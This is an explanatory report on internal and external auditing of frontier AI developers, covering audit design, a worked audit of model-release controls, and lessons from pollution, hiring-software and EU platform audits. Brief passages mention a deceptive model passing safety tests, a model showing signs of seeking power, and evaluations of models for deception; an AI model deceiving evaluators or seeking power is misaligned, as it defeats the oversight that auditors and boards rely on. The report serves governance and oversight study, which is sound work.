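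Schuett considers this lack of information especially dangerous in frontier AI. Models can gain harmful abilities that nobody predicted, users find ways around safeguards, and a stolen or openly released model can spread quickly. The methods for assessing these risks are new, so some are probably flawed, and the people best placed to notice the flaws often want a quick release. Schuett concludes that some flaws will remain unless it is someone's job to look for them.

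The first benefit Schuett expects is therefore that internal auditors would find bad risk management. For example, they could examine four common weaknesses in how developers test their models:

| Weakness | What internal auditors could do |
|---|---|
| The developer never tests for a particular ability | Examine how staff choose the tests, and ask industry bodies what other developers test for |
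| Laboratory results may not predict behavior in the real world | Try to predict later results from earlier ones, to see how well the tests generalize |
| The people who built the model also judge it | Attend discussions of the results and challenge biased readings |
| A test records what a model does but not why, so a deceptive model could pass | Test how far the model can deceive its evaluators |

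The last task requires research skills that few auditors have. An auditor who attends discussions of test results and helps decide what a result means may later have to audit that decision. It would be safer for the auditor to question the reasoning and leave the decision to managers.

Internal auditors could also hire outside hackers to look for security weaknesses, and they could check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Some frameworks commit the developer to pausing work if its safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. Because a pause would be very expensive, the staff involved have a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are good enough. An internal auditor could attend the meetings, read the documents and interview the staff to see whether they had seriously considered a pause.

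A second benefit is a better-informed board. Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary example. Its directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and some reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. After protests from employees and the public, Altman returned and several directors resigned. Schuett admits it's hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. The case provides some evidence that boards can lack information, but less that internal audit would supply it.

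Finally, internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer sees signs that a model is seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who objects to its release. The engineer could tell internal audit, which is independent of the research lead and can inform the board without sending secrets outside the company. Internal auditors don't usually do this, and it would work only if employees trusted the team to protect their identities.

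Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good audit teams, so these associations don't prove that internal audit caused the improvements. Nobody has studied the effect at a frontier developer.

### The limits Schuett concedes

Internal audit slows down senior researchers, who have to answer questions and produce records, and who may resist if they expect criticism. A serious finding could also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, but Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably still have found flaws in some of its methods. Correcting the methods and repeating the assessment might have taken weeks or months more.

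Schuett argues that such a delay can benefit the company too. Haste can be expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion in market value after the company's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors can also punish a company for falling behind its rivals, so a developer that thought only about its share price might still release early.

Schuett concedes that executives might put informal pressure on the function and that its quality depends on its staff. Few candidates know both AI and internal auditing, so Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Both groups would have to develop much of their own method, because established IT auditing practices don't cover problems like unexpected abilities in a model.

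Schuett doesn't think these limits outweigh the benefits, but doesn't expect voluntary adoption to be enough. Regulation might eventually have to require an internal audit function, as European banking rules already do.

### What to audit

Schuett left open how a company should set up the function and what it would do day to day. Gomez and colleagues, writing for the AI Governance Taskforce of the London organization Arcadia Impact, address these questions. They hope to help signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, which mentions internal audit as one possible source of assurance for the board.

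Their first design choice is what the auditors should examine. They divide the work into three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, and filters that block harmful answers | Quickly, as people find new ways around safeguards | High |
| System | Access to unreleased models, security of the weights, monitoring, and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
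| Governance | Who decides on a release, what they know, and whether concerns reach the board | Slowest | Low |

Gomez and colleagues find that an audit at only one level misses something. A model-level audit might show that a filter blocks 97 percent of harmful requests, but not whether anyone would notice the other 3 percent. A system-level audit could test the monitoring without showing how often the filter fails. A governance audit may find good committees and policies at a company whose technical defenses don't work. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, yet it left a known software flaw unpatched, and attackers used it.

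Covering all three levels gives the board the fullest picture but costs the most. A new team could reasonably start with the system and governance levels, because auditors from other industries already have many of the necessary skills. Outside evaluators currently do more model testing than anything else, so an internal team would add the most by auditing the company's systems and decisions.

### Who should do the work

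The second choice is whether to employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know how the company works, can follow a problem from one year to the next, and can examine secret material without taking it off the company's systems. But outsiders may doubt the independence of employees, especially if the company recruits its auditors from the safety team and they then review tests they recently designed.

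An outside firm hired to do internal audit can start quickly, with a tested method and experience from other companies. But it might struggle to tell whether an unfamiliar AI control works in practice, and it would need access to some of the developer's most dangerous secrets. If it also sells consulting services, it may want to please its client. Monzo, a British online bank, began with a fully outsourced function in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

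Gomez and colleagues favor a hybrid, in which the company employs a chief audit executive (the head of internal audit) who brings in outside specialists as needed. For example, a biologist or security expert might join for a few weeks to examine one set of tests. The chief audit executive sets priorities, reports to the board and checks that managers fix the problems. In their comparison, the hybrid does best, or ties for best, on independence, expertise and cost, and only a fully in-house team carries less risk of leaks.

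The hybrid arrangement is also easier to adjust. The company could let only employees see the most sensitive records and have outside specialists work from answers the internal team has checked. If a model became more dangerous, the audit chief could bring in other experts without rebuilding the team.

However, a specialist who sees only answers that the internal team has prepared can judge whether those answers make sense, but not whether they leave something out. The specialist's name could then make the report look more independent than it is. At a minimum, the report should distinguish what the specialist checked directly from what the internal team supplied.

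### How often, and with what access

Gomez and colleagues distinguish between updating the audit plan and carrying out the audits. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, requires a new risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends reviewing the assessment every quarter. Updating the plan takes fairly few resources, mostly the chief audit executive's time. The audits require substantial resources and can take specialists away from safety work for weeks.

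In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a developer would release three or four models between yearly audits. An audit's findings about the approval process might still apply to all of these models, but its findings about a filter could be out of date after the first release.

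Outside threats can change just as fast. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but closely directed the operation themselves. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. An audit plan that the board approved in July could have given too little time to monitoring for this kind of misuse.

The paper recommends different schedules for different risks. Yearly audits suit governance and stable systems. Auditors could repeat a check every quarter or six months after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. They could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks for a new danger that the audit plan doesn't cover, although eight weeks is about half the time between releases. Software could also check records continuously and, for instance, alert the auditors whenever a model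 goes live without a test result, though the software itself would need to be audited.

The last choice is how much the auditors may see. Professional standards call for unrestricted access to whatever they need, but a developer has good reason to limit who can reach its model weights. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four types, which they take from Homewood and colleagues:

- Structural information, such as organization charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to make decisions. It carries the least security risk.
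- Procedural information, such as testing instructions and system documents, shows how a control should work. An attacker could use it to find a way around the control.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff really do.
- Technical information includes logs, test results, training procedures and the weights themselves. It gives the most direct evidence of how a system behaves, and a leak would do the most harm.

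An auditor who sees only the first two types can judge how the company designed a control, but not whether it works. Staff under pressure may ignore a well-written procedure, as auditors found at Boeing.

The company can reduce the security risk without refusing auditors access. General auditors might see only policies and minutes, while a few technical auditors examine sensitive records on computers that have no outside connection and block copying. Apollo Research worked under similar limits when it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for deceptive behavior. OpenAI let Apollo read the models' hidden reasoning for a fixed period and capped the number of requests. If auditors still can't see enough, they should report that they can offer only limited assurance and explain why.

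### One audit from plan to board report

The following example shows how these choices can work in practice for the developer that promises to test, before release, whether each model can help with biological weapons. The details are invented, but the steps follow the method Gomez and colleagues describe.

The chief audit executive begins by reading the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework, then ranks its main risks by likelihood and impact. The release of a model with an undetected biological ability might score 3 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for impact. Multiplying the scores gives 15, which puts this risk near the top of the ranking.

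Next, the chief works out how the harm could happen. A model gains the ability, staff don't test for it or the test misses it, the company releases the model, the filter fails, and someone gets dangerous help. The company has a control at each step, and the auditors could examine any of these controls. The chief proposes starting with the tests and the release decision, and the board approves the plan. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows 100 days for a similar audit of cyberattack tests.

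The auditors first check the design of the control, which is release software meant to block any model without a passing test result. They read the software's rules and confirm that it would block such a model if it worked as described.

The auditors then check whether staff tested every model before its release. The safety team gives them a register of the year's 23 releases, but the auditors also search the records of the computers that serve customers and find 24. The model missing from the register is a small variant for one client, and nobody tested it. Staff finished testing another model two days after its launch.

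The auditors also compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released models. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. One pair doesn't match because the company trained the model further after testing it. In total, 21 of the 24 releases had a valid test in time.

The auditors still have to find out whether a bad result could have stopped a release. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which the framework halted or changed a decision, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. In this case, the records show no failed tests all year, which doesn't settle the question because the models might have been harmless or the tests might have been too easy to pass.

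The auditors therefore submit a dummy model with a failing result to a copy of the release software. The software blocks it, but the auditors notice that any one of five product managers can override the block without anyone else's approval, and that one of them did so for the model whose test finished late.

The main finding in the report might read:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
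| Finding | Three of 24 releases had no valid test before launch, and a single product manager can override the block |
| Possible effect | Customers could get a model that helps with biological weapons |
| Recommendations | Build the register from the live computers' records, and require a safety manager to approve every override |
| Managers' response | Accept the new register by March; reject the extra approval, because urgent security fixes can't wait |
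| Person responsible | Head of release engineering |

The chief presents the finding and the disagreement to the board. The directors might allow one person to approve an emergency security fix but require a second approval for any new model. In March, the auditors would compare the new register with the live records before closing the finding.

This audit would tell the board whether staff ran the tests, but not whether the tests were any good. To check that, the chief could bring in an outside biologist to rerun a few and try hard to draw out dangerous knowledge. If the biologist got useful answers from a model that had passed, the board would have a more serious problem than the three missed tests.

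### Objections and professional safeguards

Internal auditors depend on the company for their pay and careers. At an AI developer they may also own shares, so a finding that delays a major release could cost them money. Some may hope to move to a better-paid job on a product team they audit.

The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, are meant to limit management's pressure on internal auditors. The board must authorize the hiring and dismissal of the chief audit executive, who must be able to meet the directors without managers present and must confirm to the board at least once a year that internal audit is still independent. The standards also presume that auditors aren't objective about work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. A safety researcher who moves to internal audit in June therefore shouldn't audit biological tests they were responsible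 for that spring.

These rules make it harder to fire an audit chief for an unwelcome report, but they don't make the chief financially independent. Managers can still have a say in the chief's pay, because the board only has to give them its views on it. A developer could go further by letting the board set the chief's pay and by paying auditors in cash instead of shares.

Internal audit also depends on the board. If the directors ignore the report on the 24 releases, the auditors have no power to stop the next one. OpenAI's 2023 crisis suggests that even directors who distrust a chief executive may not be strong enough to act on it. Under the standards, bad news can reach the board, but the directors may not understand it or be willing to delay a profitable product. This dependence on the board is one of the strongest reasons to also give findings to someone outside the company.

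The lack of technical skill is easier to address. The standards require auditors to have or obtain the skills needed for each job, and the hybrid arrangement lets them use specialists. But a head of internal audit who knows little about AI may still choose the wrong specialists or fail to notice which questions they avoided. Hiring from the developer's own research staff would help, provided that the new auditors did not audit their former projects.

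A more basic limit is that an internal audit report normally goes only to managers and the board, so customers and governments may never learn of a serious finding. Confidentiality may encourage staff to speak openly, but it also lets a company advertise its audit team while ignoring what the team finds. Schuett mentions a related worry that being seen to have an outside audit can matter more to a company's reputation than what the audit contains.

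The internal audit profession's main check on its auditors is a review by outsiders. At least once every five years, an independent assessor must examine whether the internal audit function follows the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards and give the full results directly to the board. At an AI developer, the assessor might open the file from an audit of the company's tests for biological risks, check that the evidence supports the auditors' conclusion, and ask whether managers tried to change the report.

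Such a review would help a board that suspected its auditors of being too friendly with managers. But a developer that released a model every 110 days would release about 16 in five years. The company may also choose a cheaper version, in which the auditors assess themselves and an outsider confirms the result. In either case, the reviewer judges the audit team rather than the safety of the models, and the company doesn't have to publish the conclusion. A developer with a new internal audit function should probably have its first outside review after a year or two.

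### What developers have now

In the 2024 revision, Schuett wrote that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function, but that they might have structures they hadn't made public. Anthropic, at least, now has an Internal Audit team, though its job advertisements describe mainly financial work.

Anthropic advertised for a *Head of Business Controls* to lead the team's financial audit work as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The role also covers compliance with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that makes listed US companies assess their controls over financial reporting. A second advertisement, for a *Head of IT SOX*, covers the computer systems behind those controls. Another, for a compliance post, lists Internal Audit among the groups that would receive reports on key risks and the health of the compliance program.

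None of this is evidence that the team audits safety tests, although some of its skills would apply to that work. Someone who checks whether an unauthorized employee can change the accounting software could also check whether a product manager can release an untested model. Anthropic has a separate team that looks for ways its methods of controlling models could fail. Schuett suggests that internal auditors might do similar work. However, a research team isn't an internal audit function unless it is independent of management and reports to the board.

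Other companies' documents also don't make clear whether internal audit covers safety. Microsoft's 2025 framework is still the clearest written link between internal audit and frontier models, but it doesn't show what the auditors have examined. The *Audit Committee Charter* of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, makes the committee responsible for overseeing financial reporting and the system of internal controls. The committee could ask for an audit of model releases under those duties, but the charter doesn't show whether it has.

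### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Nasdaq does not require listed companies to have an internal audit function, though another stock exchange might have required one.

*Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), the law firm Weil's comparison of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq, explains that every company listed on the NYSE must have an internal audit function overseen by its audit committee. The function must give managers and the committee continuing assessments of risk management and internal controls. A company may hire an outside firm for this, but not the firm that audits its accounts. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule but withdrew it after receiving comment letters, according to Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet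 Internal Audit Requirements*.

Even the NYSE may soon relax its requirement for new companies, which currently have a year after listing to set up an internal audit function. *IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026) reports that the exchange proposed in August to extend this to five years. If Anthropic had listed there, its deadline would have been November 2027 under the existing rule and November 2031 under the proposal.

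The NYSE argues that newly listed companies are busy hiring staff and improving their accounting, and would build a better internal audit function if they had more time. It adds that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and outside audits of their accounts would protect investors in the meantime. This argument is reasonable for financial statements but not for AI safety, because neither protection would reveal that a developer had skipped a biological test. The existing NYSE rule wouldn't guarantee an audit of such tests either, since it doesn't list the risks that auditors must examine.

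Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes an unusual board to which internal auditors might report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A separate company that the co-founders control has 50.1 percent of the votes in elections for the other directors. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board.

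The filing describes Anthropic as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors, but they do need an independent audit committee, a requirement that newly listed companies can phase in. Internal auditors at Anthropic could therefore report to directors who don't work for the company. The trust's power over the board might also make those directors more willing to support a finding that delayed a release. But the trust's independence would help only if the auditors examined safety, and Nasdaq lets the company decide whether they do.

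## What compulsory audits have done in other fields

The first compulsory audits of frontier developers won't begin in Illinois until 2028, so nobody knows yet how well they will work. Governments have required outside audits in other fields for longer, and researchers have checked the results in three of them: factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, hiring software in New York City, and large online platforms in the European Union. In all three, the company normally hires its own auditor, as a developer will in Illinois.

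### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The report goes to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), although the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the board had to recertify them every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose certification. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees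 on average for an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The four economists worked with the board on a two-year experiment, in 2009 and 2010, with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random selection placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

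- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

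Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants under the old system. Comparing these with the auditors' readings shows how often auditors reported that a plant was within the legal limit when it wasn't. The percentages below are derived from the study's estimates for all pollutants combined.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
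|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The auditors appear to have invented results for soot and dust in chimney gases. Under the old system, they reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The repeat measurements found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. A reading slightly below the limit suited everyone because it showed compliance without looking suspiciously low.

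The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the reform applied, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting remained. Auditors in the reformed system reported 39 percent of plants as just below the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

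Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

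The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, and they also risked the most from an honest report. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It made such threats in under 10 percent of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Because the reforms were introduced as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at all the reformed plants at the same time. The reforms probably depend on one another. An auditor could collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody repeated the measurements, and an assigned auditor could still take a bribe.

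Auditors in Illinois will have the same reason to please their clients. Gujarat's rules on qualifications, certification and rotation didn't remove it, so California's rules on who may audit may have limited effect. Neither state's law provides for routine repeat checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a second assessment, but developers would still choose their verifiers. AB 1's state-assigned evaluators more closely resemble Gujarat's assigned auditors.

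Repeat checks would work well for factual claims about AI safety. A second team could pull the same fifty test logs as the auditor, compare the dates with the release dates, and count the late tests the auditor missed. Repeat checks would be less useful for judging whether a test was adequate. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of soot and dust per cubic meter, and any competent team with the right instrument could measure the level. No such limit or instrument exists for deciding whether a test of a model's biological-weapons risk is good enough, so a regulator that wanted to reward accurate auditors would first have to decide whose answer was right.

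The audit market is also different. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only four firms could audit a frontier developer, a random draw might often pick one with a conflict of interest. An auditor may also need months to learn how a developer works, and yearly draws would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complex clients for longer than a year.

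More honest reports probably reduced pollution because the board could shut a plant down. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, so equally honest reports there might change developers' behavior less, unless customers or investors react to them.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

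Local Law 144 mainly requires the auditor to calculate the share of each sex and racial group that the software selects, then divide it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. Suppose a tool advances 150 of 500 men (30 percent) and 130 of 500 women (26 percent). The women's "impact ratio" is 26 ÷ 30, or 0.87. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has still met its duty to have an audit.

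Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024, after more than a year of searching. It found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimates that over 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

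These numbers aren't proof that most employers are breaking the law, because it covers only some tools. A tool counts if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgment. The employer decides whether its tool meets this test, so a company whose recruiters read each résumé alongside the software's score can conclude that it needs no audit.

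A missing audit can have other innocent explanations. Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Others put their audits on pages that are hard to find. An outsider who sees no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has an exempt tool, has hidden the page or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

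Even a published audit may reveal little. Gerchick and colleagues found that many results could change if the auditor knew the sex and race of every applicant. Suppose another 300 applicants in the earlier example had left the question about sex blank, and the tool had advanced 20 of them. If all 300 were women, the tool would have advanced 150 of 800 women, or 18.75 percent. The impact ratio would fall from 0.87 to about 0.63, well below the rule of thumb.

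The law also leaves auditors to decide how to access the software and what further evidence to collect (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same tool in quite different ways.

City officials did little to make up for these weaknesses. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

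The department relied on complaints to find violations, but complaints often didn't reach it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent went to the wrong place. The department has since agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include training its staff and asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

Something like null compliance could occur in Illinois. If a developer publishes no audit in 2029, outsiders may not know whether it broke the law or kept all its models below 10^26 operations, since developers don't always disclose how much computing they use. But this should be easier to resolve than in New York, where any employer might be using a covered tool. Illinois officials could ask each of the few frontier developers about its computing and revenue, then publish a list of those that need an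 audit.

The comptroller's findings are more worrying for AI. Checking a bias audit requires little more than reading a short table and a list of legal requirements, yet the department apparently missed most of the problems. An audit of a frontier developer will be longer, partly redacted and much harder to judge. Officials without specialist help could easily accept a weak report. Illinois might then have a published audit from every developer without knowing whether any was thorough.

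Gerchick and colleagues found that employers in New York often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard to compare results over time. They recommend a central archive and a standard format. Illinois has avoided this problem by requiring developers to send a redacted copy of each audit to two state offices, so the state could build such an archive.

### Audits of online platforms in the European Union

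The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest parallel to the frontier AI laws, because it also requires companies to assess open-ended risks from their own technology. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Article 37 also requires each company to pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the act at least once a year.

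*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must reach a conclusion with "a reasonable level of assurance". In auditing, this means high but not absolute confidence. The auditor needs enough evidence to say that the company complied, not just that nothing suspicious turned up. Article 37, quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows three opinions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

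OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon need one of these audits. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The audit will cover OpenAI's duties under the DSA, such as handling illegal content. It won't replace an audit of how the company manages the risk that its models could help someone build a weapon.

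The audits have produced plenty of criticism of the platforms. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second yearly round, 19 of which gave a negative overall opinion. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in how the system looks. The results for individual obligations were much better:

| Opinions on individual obligations | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
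|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A few failures are apparently enough to make the overall opinion negative. The percentages also leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The most common failure was not promptly telling people what the platform had decided about content they reported and how they could appeal. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43 percent of the second-round reports. These findings are some evidence that auditors will criticize the clients who pay them, at least when a rule is specific and a breach is easy to document.

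Auditors were much more lenient about systemic risks. Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that in the first round, X was the only company to receive a negative opinion on its duties to assess and reduce these risks. The auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. Few asked whether the platform had found the right risks or whether its safeguards worked.

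One reason is that the audited companies supplied some of the criteria. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined how the accounting firm EY audited Facebook. EY used the law's wording as its criteria and added "management's definition" where Facebook had one. For example, the DSA requires platforms to decide on users' complaints in a timely way, and Facebook defined this as within 72 hours. An auditor using that definition can check whether Facebook met its own deadline, but not whether 72 hours is fast enough. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out any opinion on how to interpret the law.

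Holznagel argues that auditors can't assess compliance with a law without deciding what it means, even if they sometimes disagree, as judges do. The auditors have a partial defense, because under the Commission's detailed rules they must base their criteria partly on information from the company, including its benchmarks, and there is no settled standard for a good assessment of systemic risk. Publishing the definitions is also useful, because regulators and the public can now object to them.

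Auditors also gave the public no opinion on some of the most important duties, including those that most worried the regulator. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating the company, and KPMG did the same on six for TikTok. Both firms said the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

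The auditors rarely tested how the platforms' software behaved in practice. EY, KPMG and Deloitte, which did 17 of the first 19 audits, stated in reports that they gave no opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms, even though platforms must give auditors all relevant data. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors used a general standard from the accounting profession, suited to systems that change slowly.

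An auditor who relies on a platform's documents can be misled. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok, which tells users why it recommends a video. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok provides explanations would miss that some are false. The researchers recommend using simulated accounts, for instance to see which advertisements a platform shows to a teenager.

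X's change of auditor shows the main risk of letting companies choose their auditors, that they can replace a critical one. In the first round, FTI Consulting reached conclusions even on subjects under investigation. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. For the second round it hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. BDO gave no negative opinions on individual obligations, although its overall opinion was still negative because of the investigations.

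X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and it was one of only two of the original 19 services to do so. Most companies kept auditors who had given them at least some negative opinions. The DSA audits show that a company can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one, and that the public record can improve without the company fixing the problems, but they don't show that every auditor gives in to its client.

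The same thing could happen in Illinois, where a developer can change auditors every year. The criteria could be an even bigger problem there, because the developer writes the whole framework that the auditor mostly checks it against, while Facebook defined only some of the terms in a law. A developer that promised "appropriate testing" could define "appropriate" itself, and an auditor who followed EY's example would accept that definition.

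Auditors in Illinois might also decline to give a conclusion on anything the attorney general is investigating. The act requires them to state whether the developer has substantially complied, but auditors under the DSA withheld opinions on compliance even though that law requires them. Lawmakers could prohibit auditors from withholding a conclusion solely because an investigation is under way.

The EU has done better than New York at showing who must have an audit. The Commission publicly designates each platform, so KPMG could see that the shopping site Temu, designated in May 2024, hadn't published a report by December 2025. The audit reports are harder to use. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the third round as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and the publication that ran it built an AI tool to search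 the documents. Reports on frontier developers could have the same problem, and redactions would make them harder to follow.

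## How the proposals compare, and whether internal audit can replace external audit

The table compares the laws, bills and proposals with an internal audit function.

| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor checks, and against what | How often | Who reads the result | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developer | Developer | Conduct, against section 10 of the Act, including the developer's framework | Yearly from 2028 | Developer in full; public and two state offices with redactions | Nothing automatic; the attorney general can seek penalties |
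| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer | Developer | Controls, against state law; IVOs can also assess risks by their own methods | Only when a developer wants an audit | Developer | Suggested remedies, with no duty to adopt them |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Conduct, against the developer's framework | Yearly | Developer in full; public with redactions; the bill is inconsistent about officials | Nothing automatic; penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations |
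| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | Framework, governance and safeguards, against an "acceptable" level of risk | Continuing, with a report at least every six months | Developer and Under Secretary in full; public with redactions | Developer must respond within 14 days; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
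| California's AB 1 | State | Not in the sponsor's summary | Developer's handling of catastrophic risk; the summary names no yardstick | Continuing | Not in the summary | State can issue emergency orders |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Presumably the developer | Outsiders test models for each systemic risk; insiders assess the company's processes | Outside tests before release, with exceptions; internal assurance has no fixed schedule | AI Office for outside tests; board for internal assurance | Developer must not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable; the AI Office can act under the AI Act |
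| AI Assurance Levels | Open at the lower levels | Someone other than the developer from AAL-3 | The company's claims and practices, against its policies, the law and best practice | Once or twice a year, after major changes, and by automated checks | Board in full; public in summary | Nothing, unless a law, customer or insurer requires action |
| Internal audit function | Board, with managers' advice | Developer | Risk management and controls, against the company's rules and professional standards | All year, following a plan | Board and managers | Board decides |

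The developer chooses its assessor under almost every law and proposal. Only AB 1 clearly gives the choice to the state, so it comes closest to the reform that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest. The Illinois Act already makes each large developer pay a share of the state's cost of administering it. Legislators could move closer to the Gujarat reform by adding auditors' fees to this charge and having the state pay the auditors, although someone would still have to choose them.

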